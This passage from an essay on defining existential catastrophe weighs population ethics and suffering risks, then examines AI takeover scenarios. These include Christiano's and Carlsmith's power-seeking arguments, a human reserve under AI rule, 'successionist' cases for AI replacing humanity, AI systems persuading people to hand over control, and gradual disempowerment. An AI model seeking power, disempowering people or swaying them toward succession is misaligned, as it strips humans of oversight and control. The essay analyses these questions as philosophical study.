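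Extinction would bring other losses besides the deaths and the missing future lives. *High risk, low reward* lists unfinished projects, the end of every nation, culture and family, and the end of art, science, music and philosophy. Some of these matter on a person-affecting view, because someone who has spent decades on a cathedral or a cancer cure has a stake in whether others finish it. The end of music is harder to count on such a view if the loss is supposed to be independent of any listener. Greaves notes that some philosophers think extinction might be enormously bad for reasons unrelated to welfare, so someone can reject totalism and still be very concerned about extinction.

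### Scoring AI by the interests of people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) applies the person-affecting standard to AI. He leaves future generations for later work and sets aside complications such as digital minds with moral status.

His simplest model assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Suppose launching it immediately has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once. The launch raises life expectancy if

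(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%. If success would extend the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the limit falls to 33%.

The 97% figure is based on averages. At a risk of 96%, the average is 0.04 × 1,400 = 56 years, which is more than 40, but by far the most likely result is that everyone dies at once. Few people would take that gamble with their own lives, partly because they value the next ten years more than ten years in the distant future. Bostrom allows for this in later models by making the value of a life proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74. Applied to the simple model, this lowers the limit only to about 93%.

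Including safety research in the models changes the results more. Under many assumptions, Bostrom finds it best to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it fully, because researchers will learn most once they can study the real system. He also points out that, among people now alive, the old and the sick gain most from an early launch, while the young and healthy lose less by waiting. He does not treat the models as policy advice, since a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

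Suppose a 50-year delay would cut the risk from 20% to 10%. With an immediate launch, people now alive can expect 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 more years. With the delay, at a constant death rate of one in 40 a year, only about 29% of them would live to see the launch, and the average falls to about 390 years. But the delay raises the chance of a long future from 80% to 90%, which gives someone who counts all future generations a strong reason to wait.

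Under the person-affecting standard, even a safety measure can count as an existential catastrophe. If the world is about to launch the system with a 20% risk, a permanent ban would cut the average remaining life from 1,120 years to 40. Judged by the size of that 96% loss, the ban would qualify even if humanity went on to flourish for a million years without superintelligence.

### Objections to neutrality about new people

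The word "neutral" in Narveson's slogan is hard to define precisely. Suppose a society can add a billion people with good lives, add the same billion with wonderful lives, or add nobody. If "neutral" means "equally good", then adding the billion people is exactly as good as adding nobody, whether their lives are good or wonderful, so the two additions must be equally good. But the wonderful lives are plainly better for the people who live them. Sotala and Gloor quote Greaves, who wrote in an earlier paper that it is remarkably difficult to formulate an acceptable theory that captures this idea of neutrality.

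Neutral could instead mean "incomparable", but this leads to a problem John Broome calls greediness. Suppose there are equal numbers of existing and possible people.

| Option | Each existing person's welfare | Each new person's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Add nobody | 50 | – |
| Add good lives | 50 | 10 |
| Add better lives at a cost | 45 | 20 |

The last two options contain the same people, and the one that harms existing people gives the new people more than it takes from the existing ones. Suppose it is therefore the better of the two. If adding nobody were better still, it would also be better than simply adding good lives, which contradicts neutrality. So adding nobody is not better than the option that makes every existing person worse off. By the same reasoning, an AI transition that harmed everyone now alive might be no worse than leaving things as they are, provided it also created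 enough happy digital minds. People usually adopt a person-affecting view to avoid conclusions like this.

Parfit's non-identity problem is another standard objection to person-affecting views. Two different policies for governing AI would affect who meets and has children, and within a century or two would produce entirely different populations. Suppose everyone in one population has a wonderful life and everyone in the other has a life barely worth living. Nobody in the worse future would have existed in the better one, so the policy that led to it harmed none of them, and a strict person-affecting view gives no reason to reject that policy.

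Many people with person-affecting sympathies therefore see no reason to create a happy person but a strong reason not to create a miserable one. This lets them object to a dictatorship that will torture people who are not yet born, but it also makes Common-sense utopia look bad. If one in a million of its people had a miserable life, that would be 100,000 people at any time, and the happiness of new people could not make up for their misery. A painless Empty world would then be the better outcome. Sotala and Gloor note that the philosophers David Benatar and Christoph Fehige hold even stricter views, on which adding a life is neutral only if it contains no suffering or frustrated preferences.

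### Futures worse than extinction

Other people give priority to preventing suffering, regardless of who exists. Sotala and Gloor define a suffering risk, or s-risk, as the risk of an astronomical amount of severe suffering, far more than all the suffering in Earth's history. *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016) defines s-risks as risks of events that cause suffering in "cosmically significant amounts", meaning significant compared with the future suffering we expect and could affect.

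These definitions can classify the same event differently. Suppose Earth's history so far contains one unit of suffering, and we expect a billion units in the part of the future we can influence. An event that adds a thousand units easily meets Sotala and Gloor's definition but not the other, because it increases expected suffering by only a millionth.

Bostrom's early chart of risks had no category worse than extinction. It graded a risk by how many people it affects and how severely, and the highest severity was "terminal", which meant death for a person and extinction for humanity. His 2013 version added the label "hellish" but gave no example of a hellish outcome for the whole world. Sotala and Gloor supply one, a "global hellscape", and compare it to a person being tortured for a long time and then killed. They also cite a survey in which most hospital patients with severe illnesses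 rated some conditions, such as being unable to get out of bed, as worse than death. Although the patients were mostly imagining these conditions, the survey shows that ordinary people consider some fates worse than death.

If outcomes can only be existential, ambivalent or good, a hellscape has to be classed as existential, in the same category as Empty world. The Center on Long-Term Risk criticizes the term "existential risk" for lumping the two together.

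Grouping Empty world and a hellscape together as existential can reverse a decision. Suppose a good future is worth 1, Empty world 0 and a hellscape −100. One AI policy has a 10% chance of leading to Empty world, and another has a 5% chance of leading to the hellscape. Otherwise, both lead to the good future. The second policy halves existential risk, but its expected value is 0.95 − 5 = −4.05, compared with 0.9 for the first. A totalist and someone who gives extra weight to suffering would both prefer the first policy, because the value of −100 already accounts for the hellscape's size.

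Not every s-risk threatens an existential catastrophe. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already contains 10³⁵ happy ones. The event involves vastly more suffering than all of human history. But if a unit of suffering counts as much as a unit of happiness, it reduces the future's value by about one ten-billionth, far below any threshold for an existential catastrophe.

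Sotala and Gloor distinguish three kinds of bad outcome, and a single future may fit more than one:

- Astronomical suffering: at some time, enough people suffer horribly to overwhelm all the suffering in Earth's history, even if they are a small part of the population.
- Net suffering: at some time, people with mostly unhappy lives outnumber people with mostly happy ones.
- Pan-generational net suffering: mostly unhappy lives outnumber mostly happy ones among everyone who will ever live.

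A divided cosmos contains astronomical suffering, but happy people might still outnumber unhappy ones. Sotala and Gloor expect classical utilitarians to accept such an outcome if even more happiness couldn't be achieved without it, but never to accept pan-generational net suffering. The second claim assumes that happy and unhappy lives are about equally intense. If 51 people had lives worth −1 and 49 had lives worth +100, the total would be +4,849, and a totalist would consider the outcome very good even though most people were unhappy.

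None of the three kinds has to be permanent. In an example from Greaves, a sadist fills one century with torment. This is an astronomical suffering outcome, but it is not an existential catastrophe by her definition, which requires permanence. Someone whose main concern is suffering would still count it among the worst events in history.

### How much weight suffering gets

People who think enough happiness can outweigh any amount of suffering may still classify the same future differently, depending on how heavily they weigh suffering. Suppose a future contains 100 units of happiness for each unit of suffering. Someone who counts suffering ten times as heavily as happiness prefers this future to Empty world, while someone who counts it a thousand times as heavily prefers Empty world. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports that some notable effective altruists privately estimated the ratio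 of future happiness to suffering at a million to one. It considers this much too high, because nobody can rule out so many unforeseen ways for the future to go wrong.

Some views reject any such rate. One holds that no amount of happiness can make up for torture. Another, which Sotala and Gloor trace to Epicureanism and Buddhism, holds that happiness is the absence of suffering. On that view, Empty world is as good as any future could be, since nobody there suffers or craves anything, and Common-sense utopia is slightly worse because a little suffering remains. Many people would take this ranking as a refutation of the view. The Center on Long-Term Risk advises people with suffering-focused values to cooperate with those who want humanity to survive, and to concentrate on preventing the worst futures.

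Squiggle world is neutral on these views only because nothing in it can feel. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* divides s-risks into incidental ones, which are side effects of pursuing some other goal; agential ones, in which somebody intends the harm; and natural ones, which nobody causes. A misaligned AI could easily produce the incidental kind. It might build worker machines that can suffer, or run detailed simulations of Earth's past for scientific purposes. If the workers that build the squiggles can suffer, Squiggle world may be far worse than Empty world. But they might also feel pleasure, as the Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges, so a totalist cannot assume that an indifferent AI would make the world worse than an empty one.

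### When extinction stops working as a benchmark

Greaves's condition for an existential catastrophe, E − E(C) > α × [E − E(X)], compares every loss with the loss from extinction. She says this benchmark identifies very bad events only if extinction is very bad.

The test gives badly wrong results for someone who expects the future to contain more bad than good. Suppose this person assigns the future an expected value of −10 and extinction a value of 0. With α at 0.5, the right side is 0.5 × (−10 − 0) = −5. An event that changes nothing causes a loss of 0, which is greater than −5, so the test counts it as an existential catastrophe. The same happens with an event that improves the future from −10 to −6, because its loss is −4.

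Greaves gives the example of someone who thinks extinction would not be bad because humans do so much harm to other animals. This person needs another benchmark, and could measure losses against the value of human lives alone. If human lives are worth +100 and the harm to animals is −110, the future is worth −10 overall, but an event must cause a loss of more than 50 to count as existential at α = 0.5. A permanent tyranny that made human lives worthless would qualify, while an event that changed nothing would not.

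Whether this repair works depends on why someone thinks extinction is not bad. It would not help someone who believes happiness has no positive value, because on that view human lives have no positive total value to lose. That person could instead use a fixed amount of suffering as the benchmark, which is close to how s-risks are defined.

### Infernotopia

*Beyond Existential Risk* argues that there is no limit to how bad a future can be. In its "Common-sense Infernotopia", all the resources of the solar system support a huge number of beings who live very long lives of excruciating suffering. A decision-maker can let this future happen or build a technology that will either make it ten times larger or painlessly end civilisation before it begins.

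If a hell with ten times as many victims is ten times as bad, the technology is worth building only if the chance of the larger hell is below 10%. The essay presents this answer as at least fairly plausible, though it mistakenly reverses the probabilities and says the chance of the painless end should be below 10%. Making a wonderful society ten times bigger may not seem to make it ten times better, but a hell that grows tenfold does seem many times worse. However bad a hell is, it seems possible to make it twice as bad by making it much bigger.

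Someone who believes in a lower limit on value has to give a strange answer to the same choice. Suppose the worst possible value is −1, the original hell is worth −0.90 and the larger one −0.99. A 90% chance of the larger hell is worth 0.9 × (−0.99) = −0.891, which is slightly better than −0.90. They should therefore accept a 90% chance of torturing ten times as many beings for a 10% chance of avoiding the hell. A person could accept this answer, but they would be treating most of the extra victims as hardly mattering.

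Views that limit how good a future can be, but not how bad, have even more trouble explaining why extinction would be bad. Suppose one star system of torment is about as bad as Common-sense utopia is good. Filling all 10²² reachable systems with torment would then give a future worth about −10²², while the best future is worth about 1. If the chance of that worst future were greater than about one in 10²², humanity's survival would be bad in expectation, and promoting extinction might be among the best things anyone could do.

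Nobody can estimate a probability that small, let alone show that the true probability is lower. A person who finds the conclusion unacceptable could give up the cap on goodness, accept a limit on badness, or refuse to let such tiny probabilities decide what to do. Each option has drawbacks, but it is hard to combine a low cap on goodness with no limit on badness and still say that human survival is good.

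### Whose idea of potential?

A different objection is that definitions based on humanity's potential depend on an ideal that most people do not share. Cremer and Kemp argue that the dominant approach to existential risk rests on three beliefs: transhumanism, which favours using technology to move beyond present human limits; total utilitarianism; and strong longtermism, which prioritises effects on the far future. Together, these beliefs imply that a future of maximal technological development could contain enormous value, especially in the lives of posthuman beings, and that failing to reach it would therefore be a catastrophe even if nobody died.

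The history of the field gives this argument some support. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres describe the first of three waves of existential risk research as built on an explicitly transhumanist and techno-utopian worldview. In Farsight, Torres describes the wider vision as one in which people become immortal, colonise the universe and create a posthuman civilisation of "trillions of trillions of people". But people can use an idea without sharing the reasons of those who introduced it, so the history does not settle what the definition requires today.

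Cremer and Kemp add that a field which claims to speak for humanity should not define catastrophe by values that the majority rejects. A moral view can be unpopular and correct, so their point is stronger as an objection to policy, where a small group that acts on its own idea of humanity's potential chooses for everyone else. Cremer and Kemp also warn that the approach leads its supporters to recommend dangerous ways of reducing risk.

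Defenders can reply that the word "potential" leaves the choice of ends open. Ord deliberately does not specify what humanity should do with its future, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord use "value" to mean whatever people care about. On this view, the aim is to survive with as many options as possible and let later generations choose among them. Critics answer that the definition is neutral only in the abstract, since Ord dwells on settling space and transforming human nature in the closing chapter of *The Precipice*.

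Suppose that after a long and fair debate, humanity chooses to remain on Earth with a population of one billion. People live well, nobody has coerced them, and every generation can reconsider the choice. If potential means the best future that is still possible, they have lost none of it, because they could still settle the galaxies.

If potential means expected value, whether the decision is an existential catastrophe depends on the values used to calculate it. Suppose a totalist expected humanity's future to be worth 0.5 before the decision, and now sees a 5% chance that a later generation will change course and regain the same prospects. One planet is worth almost nothing on the totalist scale, so the expected value falls to about 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, a loss of 95%. By that measure, the decision is an existential catastrophe, even though it was made freely after a fair debate. On the bounded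 scale that gives one flourishing star system 0.8, the same decision is an improvement. A person who values self-government above all else might call it the best possible outcome for humanity.

The reply therefore rebuts the claim that the definition requires transhumanism or total utilitarianism, because the same definition gives different verdicts under different values. It does not show that any particular verdict is neutral, so anyone who calls the small society a catastrophe has to defend the values behind that judgement.

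People can also reject the aim of keeping options open. Suppose the billion people make their choice binding by destroying their rockets and every design for building more. Ord would probably call this an existential catastrophe, because he says the same about irreversibly giving up technological progress. But the people may see permanence as essential to their choice, much as a monk might think that a vow he could easily break is no vow at all. Anyone who defines every permanent narrowing of humanity's options as a loss has already assumed that these people are wrong.

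### Would a descriptive definition help?

A definition without value judgements might let people with different moral views use the same categories. Greaves counts premature extinction as the only existing definition of this kind, but even "premature" is ambiguous. A humanity that never leaves Earth will die out when the Sun makes the planet uninhabitable, perhaps a billion years from now. If "premature" means "sooner than physically necessary", the word is descriptive and applies to this extinction. If it means "too soon", applying it requires a value judgement about how long would have been enough.

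Greaves argues that disagreement about values will appear somewhere, whether people define a category descriptively or in terms of value. Suppose a totalist and someone who thinks only suffering matters both use the descriptive category "humans die out and no successors follow". They agree that Empty world belongs in it but disagree about whether to prevent it. If the category is instead "an event that destroys most of the future's value", they agree that anything in it is terrible but disagree about whether Empty world belongs there. Greaves sees no clear advantage in either type of definition.

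She prefers to keep the evaluative definition and use it to choose which events to study, such as a permanent takeover that relies on AI. Scientists can then investigate those events in more neutral terms. Cremer and Kemp similarly propose separating the ethics of extinction and of different forms of society from the analysis of extinction and global catastrophe.

Values still affect which events people choose to study. A totalist may want to know what could permanently stop humanity from settling space, while someone focused on suffering may care more about whether digital workers can feel pain. But once researchers have described an event, people with different moral views can use the same estimate of its probability. A totalist, a person-affecting theorist and someone who cares only about suffering can all use the estimate that humans have a 5% chance of dying out without successors. They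 cannot do the same with a 5% chance of existential catastrophe until they know whose values determined what counts as one.

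## Futures ruled or inherited by AI

The choice of values matters most in classifying an AI takeover, in which control over the world passes from humans to AI systems and humans can no longer reverse the transfer. Two people can agree on everything that would follow a takeover and still disagree about whether it would be an existential catastrophe.

### Takeover, death and a bad future

In 2023 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano noted that people who asked him for the probability of a really bad outcome from AI were asking several different questions. He separated dying from having a bad future, because he thought AI systems might well take over without killing everyone. He also separated being killed by AI from being killed soon afterwards by something else, such as a war made more destructive by rapid technological change.

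Christiano used "takeover" to mean a future in which AI systems govern the world and humans have failed to build systems that share their values or care a lot about helping them. He expected such a future to be pretty bad on average, though not necessarily objectively terrible. In his guesses, "powerful AI" means AI that makes human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Christiano's guess in 2023 |
|---|---|
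| AI takeover | 22% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI, because of a takeover | 11% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI, for other reasons | 9% |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

Christiano said that his answers changed from day to day and that readers should treat them as having half a significant figure. They also predate several generations of AI systems, so they are now interesting mainly for how he added them up. His 46% for a ruined future consists of 22% for takeover, 9% for other mass deaths, and 15% for other mistakes such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments. He included the whole 22%, although he expected only about half of takeovers to kill most people. Human reserve, in which AI rules but keeps people comfortable, therefore counts towards his total for a ruined future but not his total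 for mass death.

Christiano first describes the 9% as the chance that most humans die for reasons other than a takeover, then adds it to the 46% as "extinction probability". But a war that kills most people may leave survivors who rebuild, so the sum is right only if humanity never recovers.

### Carlsmith's premise

Christiano's total takes it for granted that a takeover ruins the future. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, makes this a separate premise that readers can reject. The first five premises of his argument are predictions about the period up to 2070:

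1. People will be able to build AI systems that plan, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power.
2. They will have strong incentives to do so.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in ways that cause enormous damage, say over a trillion dollars' worth.
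5. This will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.

The sixth premise is that this disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. In 2021, Carlsmith put the probability that all six premises are true at about 5%, and a year later raised it to more than 10%.

Carlsmith uses "existential catastrophe" for an event that drastically reduces the value of the paths civilisation could realistically take, though in a footnote he doubts that this can be made precise. Like Greaves, he finds that a takeover may leave the best futures technically open, because the AI could choose to create a utopia in the same sense that Carlsmith could jump out of a window, though he won't. Using expected value instead requires an estimate of how well things would have gone without the takeover, and a standard for how much thought the probabilities should reflect. For example, someone may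 be undecided today but think it quite likely that six months of study would leave them almost certain. Carlsmith leaves these questions open and invites readers to substitute their own definition.

A more direct challenge to the sixth premise is that AI systems might use their power well. Carlsmith finds it a bad reason for optimism that all sufficiently intelligent minds might come to share the same goals because those goals are right. If a programmer builds an AI to lose at chess, making it more intelligent will not make it conclude that it should win, or reduce poverty instead, even once it understands what humans mean by "good".

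Intelligent minds might instead converge on cooperation because it benefits them. Carlsmith finds this harder to evaluate, but he thinks relying on it is unwise when one side is far more powerful than the other. He also briefly mentions the possibilities that the AI systems would be conscious and happy or would partly share human values.

The premise covers only unintentional disempowerment. Carlsmith accepts that sharing power with AI systems may eventually be right, and that some of them may have legitimate claims to political rights. He does not think humans have a deep right to rule over whatever they build. He worries that people could lose control before they are mature enough to understand what is at stake and choose wisely.

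This concern could support the premise in two ways. A takeover might be bad because people choosing carefully would probably have reached a better future. In that case, a takeover does no lasting damage if the AI happens to do what they would have chosen. Or a takeover might be bad because nobody should impose a future on humanity, however good that future is. This objection applies to every forced takeover, but showing that the imposition alone is nearly as bad as extinction requires a further argument.

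### Human reserve

*Beyond Existential Risk* counts a case much like Human reserve as existential although nobody dies, and its comparison with giant pandas suggests why. Pandas have survived, but humans decide how much land they get and what happens everywhere else, so the survival of a species is very weak evidence of the value of the world around it.

The essay's own version specifies that the AI creates a future of near-zero value, which almost settles how to classify it. Whether Human reserve also has near-zero value depends on how much the AI leaves to the humans and how the value of their lives grows with scale.

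In comments on Soares's post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Christiano argues that humans care a little about what powerless animals want, and that an AI might care a little about what humans want. He suggests that a very small share of resources might be enough to keep people alive, and imagines weaker creatures hoping that their conquerors will leave them a trillionth of the universe's resources.

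If humanity could reach 10²² stars, a trillionth of them would be ten billion. Even if people filled all of those star systems with flourishing life, the linear scale would give the reserve a score of 10⁻¹², barely above extinction. The bounded curve used earlier, which gives one flourishing star system a score of 0.8, would give the reserve almost exactly 1. The reserve would therefore be an existential catastrophe on the linear scale and a near-best future on the bounded curve.

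The high score assumes that life under AI rule is as good as life in a free society. If value is comfort multiplied by self-government, and residents of a reserve confined to one star score 0.1 for self-government, the reserve's score falls from 0.8 to 0.08. People who hold this view can call Human reserve a catastrophe even if they don't care about the wasted galaxies.

Someone who counts only people now alive could accept even an insecure reserve. If the AI cured ageing and had a 1% chance each year of closing the reserve and killing everyone in it, residents could expect to live about 100 more years. That is well above the average of 40 years that Bostrom assumes people now alive have left.

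Soares doubts that a slight concern for humans would produce anything like this reserve. He says he might pay five dollars to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but not if he could spend it helping them become wiser creatures who understand friendship. An AI with a trace of concern for humans might likewise prefer to turn them into something else. Christiano replies that most people who learned that a creature hated their help would try to help it differently.

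Another reader asked why an AI with a trace of kindness would not also have a trace of cruelty, such as a wish to watch its enemies suffer. Christiano agreed that an AI might care about humans in ways that conflict with what they want. He disputed only the claim that an AI would be so indifferent to humans that it would kill them for their atoms. Both sides are reasoning from humans, the only species whose treatment of weaker minds they can study in detail. Neither can say how much of that treatment depends on our particular history.

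### Happy successors

In Happy successors, by contrast, the universe is full of good lives, but none of them are human. In a footnote, Greaves relaxes her condition that successors be intelligent and sentient, suggesting that it matters more fundamentally that large numbers of beings with high welfare exist throughout the long future. On this view, an AI that feels nothing could wipe out humanity without causing an existential catastrophe if it then created enough happy beings of some other kind.

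The extinction definition works badly in this case. No sentient life from Earth would exist between the death of the last human and the creation of the first happy mind, so the definition would count a ten-year gap as an extinction even if the next ten billion years went wonderfully.

In 2018 Christiano asked which unaligned AI systems, those not trying to do what humans want, would make good successors. He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If the aligned future is worth 1 and extinction 0, the gamble is worth 0.9, so a good successor must produce a future worth more than 0.9. Handing the world to one would lose less than 10% of the aligned future's value, which is too little to count as existential at either threshold Greaves suggests.

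Christiano did not expect a typical unaligned AI to do so well. If forced to guess, he would say that what an unaligned AI does for its own ends makes up for about 25% of the value lost by failing to align it, though more thought might move this to 0% or above 90%. If the aligned future was otherwise certain and the rest of the value is gone, a takeover loses 75% of the value, which is existential at a threshold of 50% but not at 90%. The verdict changes across his range, because a takeover would be existential at both thresholds if the AI made up for none of the loss, and at neither if it made up for more than 90%.

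Christiano uses a strange example to explain why he thinks any unaligned AI could qualify. People might simulate the evolution of life on an Earth-like planet until a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours appears, test whether it is kind, and if so, show it the real world and hand over control. If every kind civilisation did this, each would give up its own world and receive another, and none would have to run a 10% risk of extinction. Christiano admits that the plan is hopelessly impractical and calls the reasoning "completely insane". But the simulated people would come from much the same process that produced us, and he sees no strong reason to value their future less than ours.

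One reader objected that we would trust the simulated civilisation only because we expected its values to resemble ours, so it would be aligned in the sense that matters. The dispute is partly about words, because Christiano uses "aligned" for an AI that is trying to do what its operators want, and a being can share people's values without taking their orders. But the objection does narrow his conclusion, because the example gives us far more reason to trust minds that developed as we did than to trust an AI that engineers trained to do useful work.

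Christiano would still build an aligned AI if he could. Humans with an aligned AI can still hand the universe to other minds after thinking it over, but they cannot undo a handover to an unaligned AI. He treats good successors as a fallback in case alignment proves too difficult.

### The case for succession

Some people would prefer replacement to permanent human rule. In September 2025 the AI market researcher Dan Faggella held an invitation-only symposium in New York on creating a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace humanity. *The people who want AI to replace humanity* recounts that a former member of Congress told the audience he wanted AI to remain a tool. Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with that view.

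*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that some "AI successionists" explicitly oppose human torment and destruction, though their position still allows digital species to replace us. Way of the Future, a 2015 attempt to found a new religion, went further and reportedly aimed to worship a godhead based on AI.

Christiano attributes a more cautious argument to Robin Hanson and the computer scientist Richard Sutton. On this view, humans and AI systems will probably want different things, and humans would prefer to get their own way. But humans should not make enormous sacrifices to ensure this, or keep AI systems as slaves forever, since humans would not want to be treated that way if the positions were reversed. Our ancestors also gave way to descendants whose values they would sometimes have disliked, and we have benefited from that.

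The comparison with ancestors shows that a change of values need not be a disaster, but it is less useful for judging how large a change would be acceptable. Medieval farmers and their modern descendants disagree about religion and marriage, but they all have human bodies, grow up as children and feel most of the same emotions, while an AI system might share none of these traits.

Soares partly agrees with the successionists. He would count it as a win if strange artificial minds filled the future and had their own sort of fun, even in ways he could hardly understand, and he would be thrilled by machines that cared about sentient beings everywhere. But he does not expect to get them, because he thinks AI systems built with anything like present methods would leave the universe "bleak and desolate". His dispute with successionists who hope for happy, fascinating machines is therefore mostly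 about what AI systems built this way would do.

People who want humans to continue for their own sake disagree with both of them. One of Soares's readers, a self-described "human-centric carbon chauvinist", asked why selfish desires should matter less than broad and inclusive ones.

### Consciousness, values and human continuity

Most of these positions differ on whether AI successors would be conscious, what they would want, and whether the continuation of humanity matters in itself.

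*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that people often assume unaligned AI would have no moral value because they picture a paperclip maximiser, a machine that turns everything into paperclips. Its evidence is a Twitter poll by the post's author, which may help to explain why people hold this belief but cannot show whether it is true. A related argument is that uncertainty about consciousness matters less than it seems. If AI minds had a 70% chance of being conscious and humans were certain to be, AI minds would still have the higher expected value if, when conscious, they were more than about 1.43 times as valuable as humans (0.7 × 1.43 ≈ 1). They might be that valuable if more sophisticated minds have richer experiences, but nobody knows whether they do.

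Soares thinks the probability is much lower than 70%. To show that something could have great power over the future without being conscious, he imagines a time machine that produces a random series of actions and then resets the universe, repeating this until a series happens to fill the universe with paperclips. From the outside, the machine would seem to be a brilliant planner that overcomes every obstacle, but it never has a thought. The thought experiment does not show that real AI systems work this way, because they can't reset the universe and have to learn and plan instead.

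Christiano thinks an AI's preferences matter far more than its experiences. A conscious AI ruler adds one good life, or perhaps billions if it copies itself, but its goals determine what happens in every galaxy it reaches. If pursuing those goals happened to require other conscious minds, he would still not expect those minds to add much value, because nobody would be trying to make their lives good.

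He warns that people who rightly care about the welfare of AI systems may slide into approving of whatever the systems choose to do. He finds it just as accurate to compare AI systems to corporations as to think of them as our children, as optimists do. An automated PepsiCo that spread through the universe in pursuit of some strange equivalent of profit would not obviously create anything of moral worth.

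Soares is pessimistic about AI values because AIs are shaped by a different process from the one that produced human values. Evolution favoured those of our ancestors who left descendants over many generations, in groups whose members needed one another, and concern for others was one result. Developers reward an AI for performing well at tasks they have chosen, and he thinks this process is much less likely to produce anything we would recognise as good.

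A reader suggested that training many AI systems together in settings that reward cooperation might be enough to give them some concern for others. Soares has argued elsewhere that a population of competing AI systems would still differ from evolving animals in too many ways. Neither argument includes a test, and while researchers can observe how current systems treat one another, they can't observe what a superintelligence would do once nobody could stop it.

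The third question remains open even if the successors are conscious, happy and wise. Greaves allows that a large enough loss of something other than welfare could count as an existential catastrophe, and the end of every human culture might be such a loss.

The loss of human continuity would make Happy successors existential on its own only if continuity were a very large part of what makes the future valuable. Suppose continuity accounts for a fraction *w* of the value of the best human future and welfare accounts for the rest. If the successors have as much welfare as humans would have had, replacing humanity loses exactly *w* of that value. At a threshold of 50%, continuity must therefore be worth more than all the welfare in that future. Many people who would grieve for humanity would not go that far. Those who would can say that a future without humans is worth little to them however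 happy its inhabitants are, much as parents would not accept a more talented child in exchange for their own.

How humanity is replaced also matters. AI might kill everyone, people might stop having children, or they might change themselves step by step until their descendants were digital. All three could end with the same happy civilisation. A totalist would value them almost equally, while someone with a person-affecting view would condemn mainly the first. Soares expects humanity to improve its brains dramatically in the long run, or even to replace itself with new kinds of minds, and he welcomes this as long as people choose those minds well.

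*The Memetics of AI Successionism* predicts that ideologies which present the replacement of humans by AI as desirable, heroic or inevitable will spread, because thinking about the dangers of AI is painful and these ideas offer relief. This may be a good reason to be suspicious when successionism suddenly becomes popular. But a comforting idea can still be true, and the belief that humans will always remain in charge is also comforting.

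### Losing control by degrees

The cases so far involve a takeover at an identifiable time. Jan Kulveit and his co-authors describe a slower process, which they call gradual disempowerment, that doesn't require any AI system to rebel. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI systems fill these roles, institutions have less reason to serve people, and people have less power to object.

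The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes a related distinction between decisive and accumulative risks. A decisive risk involves a sudden disaster, such as a superintelligence that escapes control. In the accumulative case, smaller harms from AI gradually weaken society until a shock that it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. This scenario still has a final trigger at a specific time, which gradual disempowerment might lack.

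Definitions that treat an existential catastrophe as an event are hard to apply to gradual losses. Suppose people make 80 decisions to hand tasks over to AI, and each reduces the remaining expected value of the future by 3%. No single decision comes near a 50% threshold, but after 23 of them more than half the value is gone, and after all 80 only about 9% remains (0.97⁸⁰ ≈ 0.09).

The simplest solution is to count the entire process as one event, just as people call a pandemic a single catastrophe even though it consists of millions of separate infections. By Greaves's condition, the whole sequence then causes a loss of 91%. This works for classifying complete histories, but it is less helpful to people living through the process, because a rule that forbids only existential catastrophes would let them approve all 80 decisions one at a time.

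Ord dates slow catastrophes to the point of no return, but there may be no such point. The chance that humans could take back control might fall from 90% to 60%, then to 30% and 5%, over half a century, and it would be reasonable to say that the catastrophe took all fifty years. A language can die out in the same way, with no one able to name the year it became impossible to save.

A comment on *Alignment and succession* points out that some versions of gradual disempowerment violate nobody's property rights. Even then, people may not have consented to the outcome. Suppose 1,000 companies each replace their managers with AI, and each replacement adds 0.05 percentage points to the chance that humanity loses control. Each company keeps the extra profit and bears only a tiny share of the risk, so they all go ahead, and the combined risk reaches 50%. Each owner agreed only to their own company's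 replacement, and most might have voted against the combined risk.

The result can also come about without anyone wanting it. *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that his company wants to build tools for people and "not entities to replace them". A company can mean this and still sell tools that employers use to replace their staff.

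Carlsmith's idea of an unintentional loss fits these cases well, because he wants humanity to choose its path with full knowledge of what it is doing, and many separate business decisions do not amount to such a choice. But his argument for expecting disempowerment relies on AI systems that seek power, so it does not show how likely gradual disempowerment is. Someone could reject his fourth and fifth premises and still fear the outcome described in the sixth.

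Humanity might also give up control in a single, open decision. Under definitions based on value, consent does not settle whether this is a catastrophe. If everyone voted to let an AI fill the universe with worthless squiggles, the outcome would have as little value as if the AI had seized power and done the same. A forced transfer to happy successors, however, might lose very little. Consent is still some evidence that an outcome is good, since people who understand a proposal and accept it have probably seen something good in it.

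AI systems could weaken that evidence by influencing the decision. Christiano worries that developers will be able to make systems that seem so human and deserving of sympathy that anyone who doubts them looks like a moral monster. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* says an ideology in favour of letting AI set humanity's goals could soon gain support. People persuaded in these ways would still be consenting, but their consent would reflect the persuasion more than the merits of the future they chose.

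Even a well-informed generation cannot consent on behalf of later ones. *Beyond Existential Risk* says that a handover to AI, voluntary or not, could lock in the future. It also proposes clauses that would require governments to reauthorise major international laws, particularly those on digital rights and resources in space. A similar clause for control by AI would make people decide openly, every few years, whether to continue an arrangement they might otherwise have drifted into. It would work only as long as people could still run the world themselves if they decided not to renew the arrangement.

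## How surveys and risk models draw the lines

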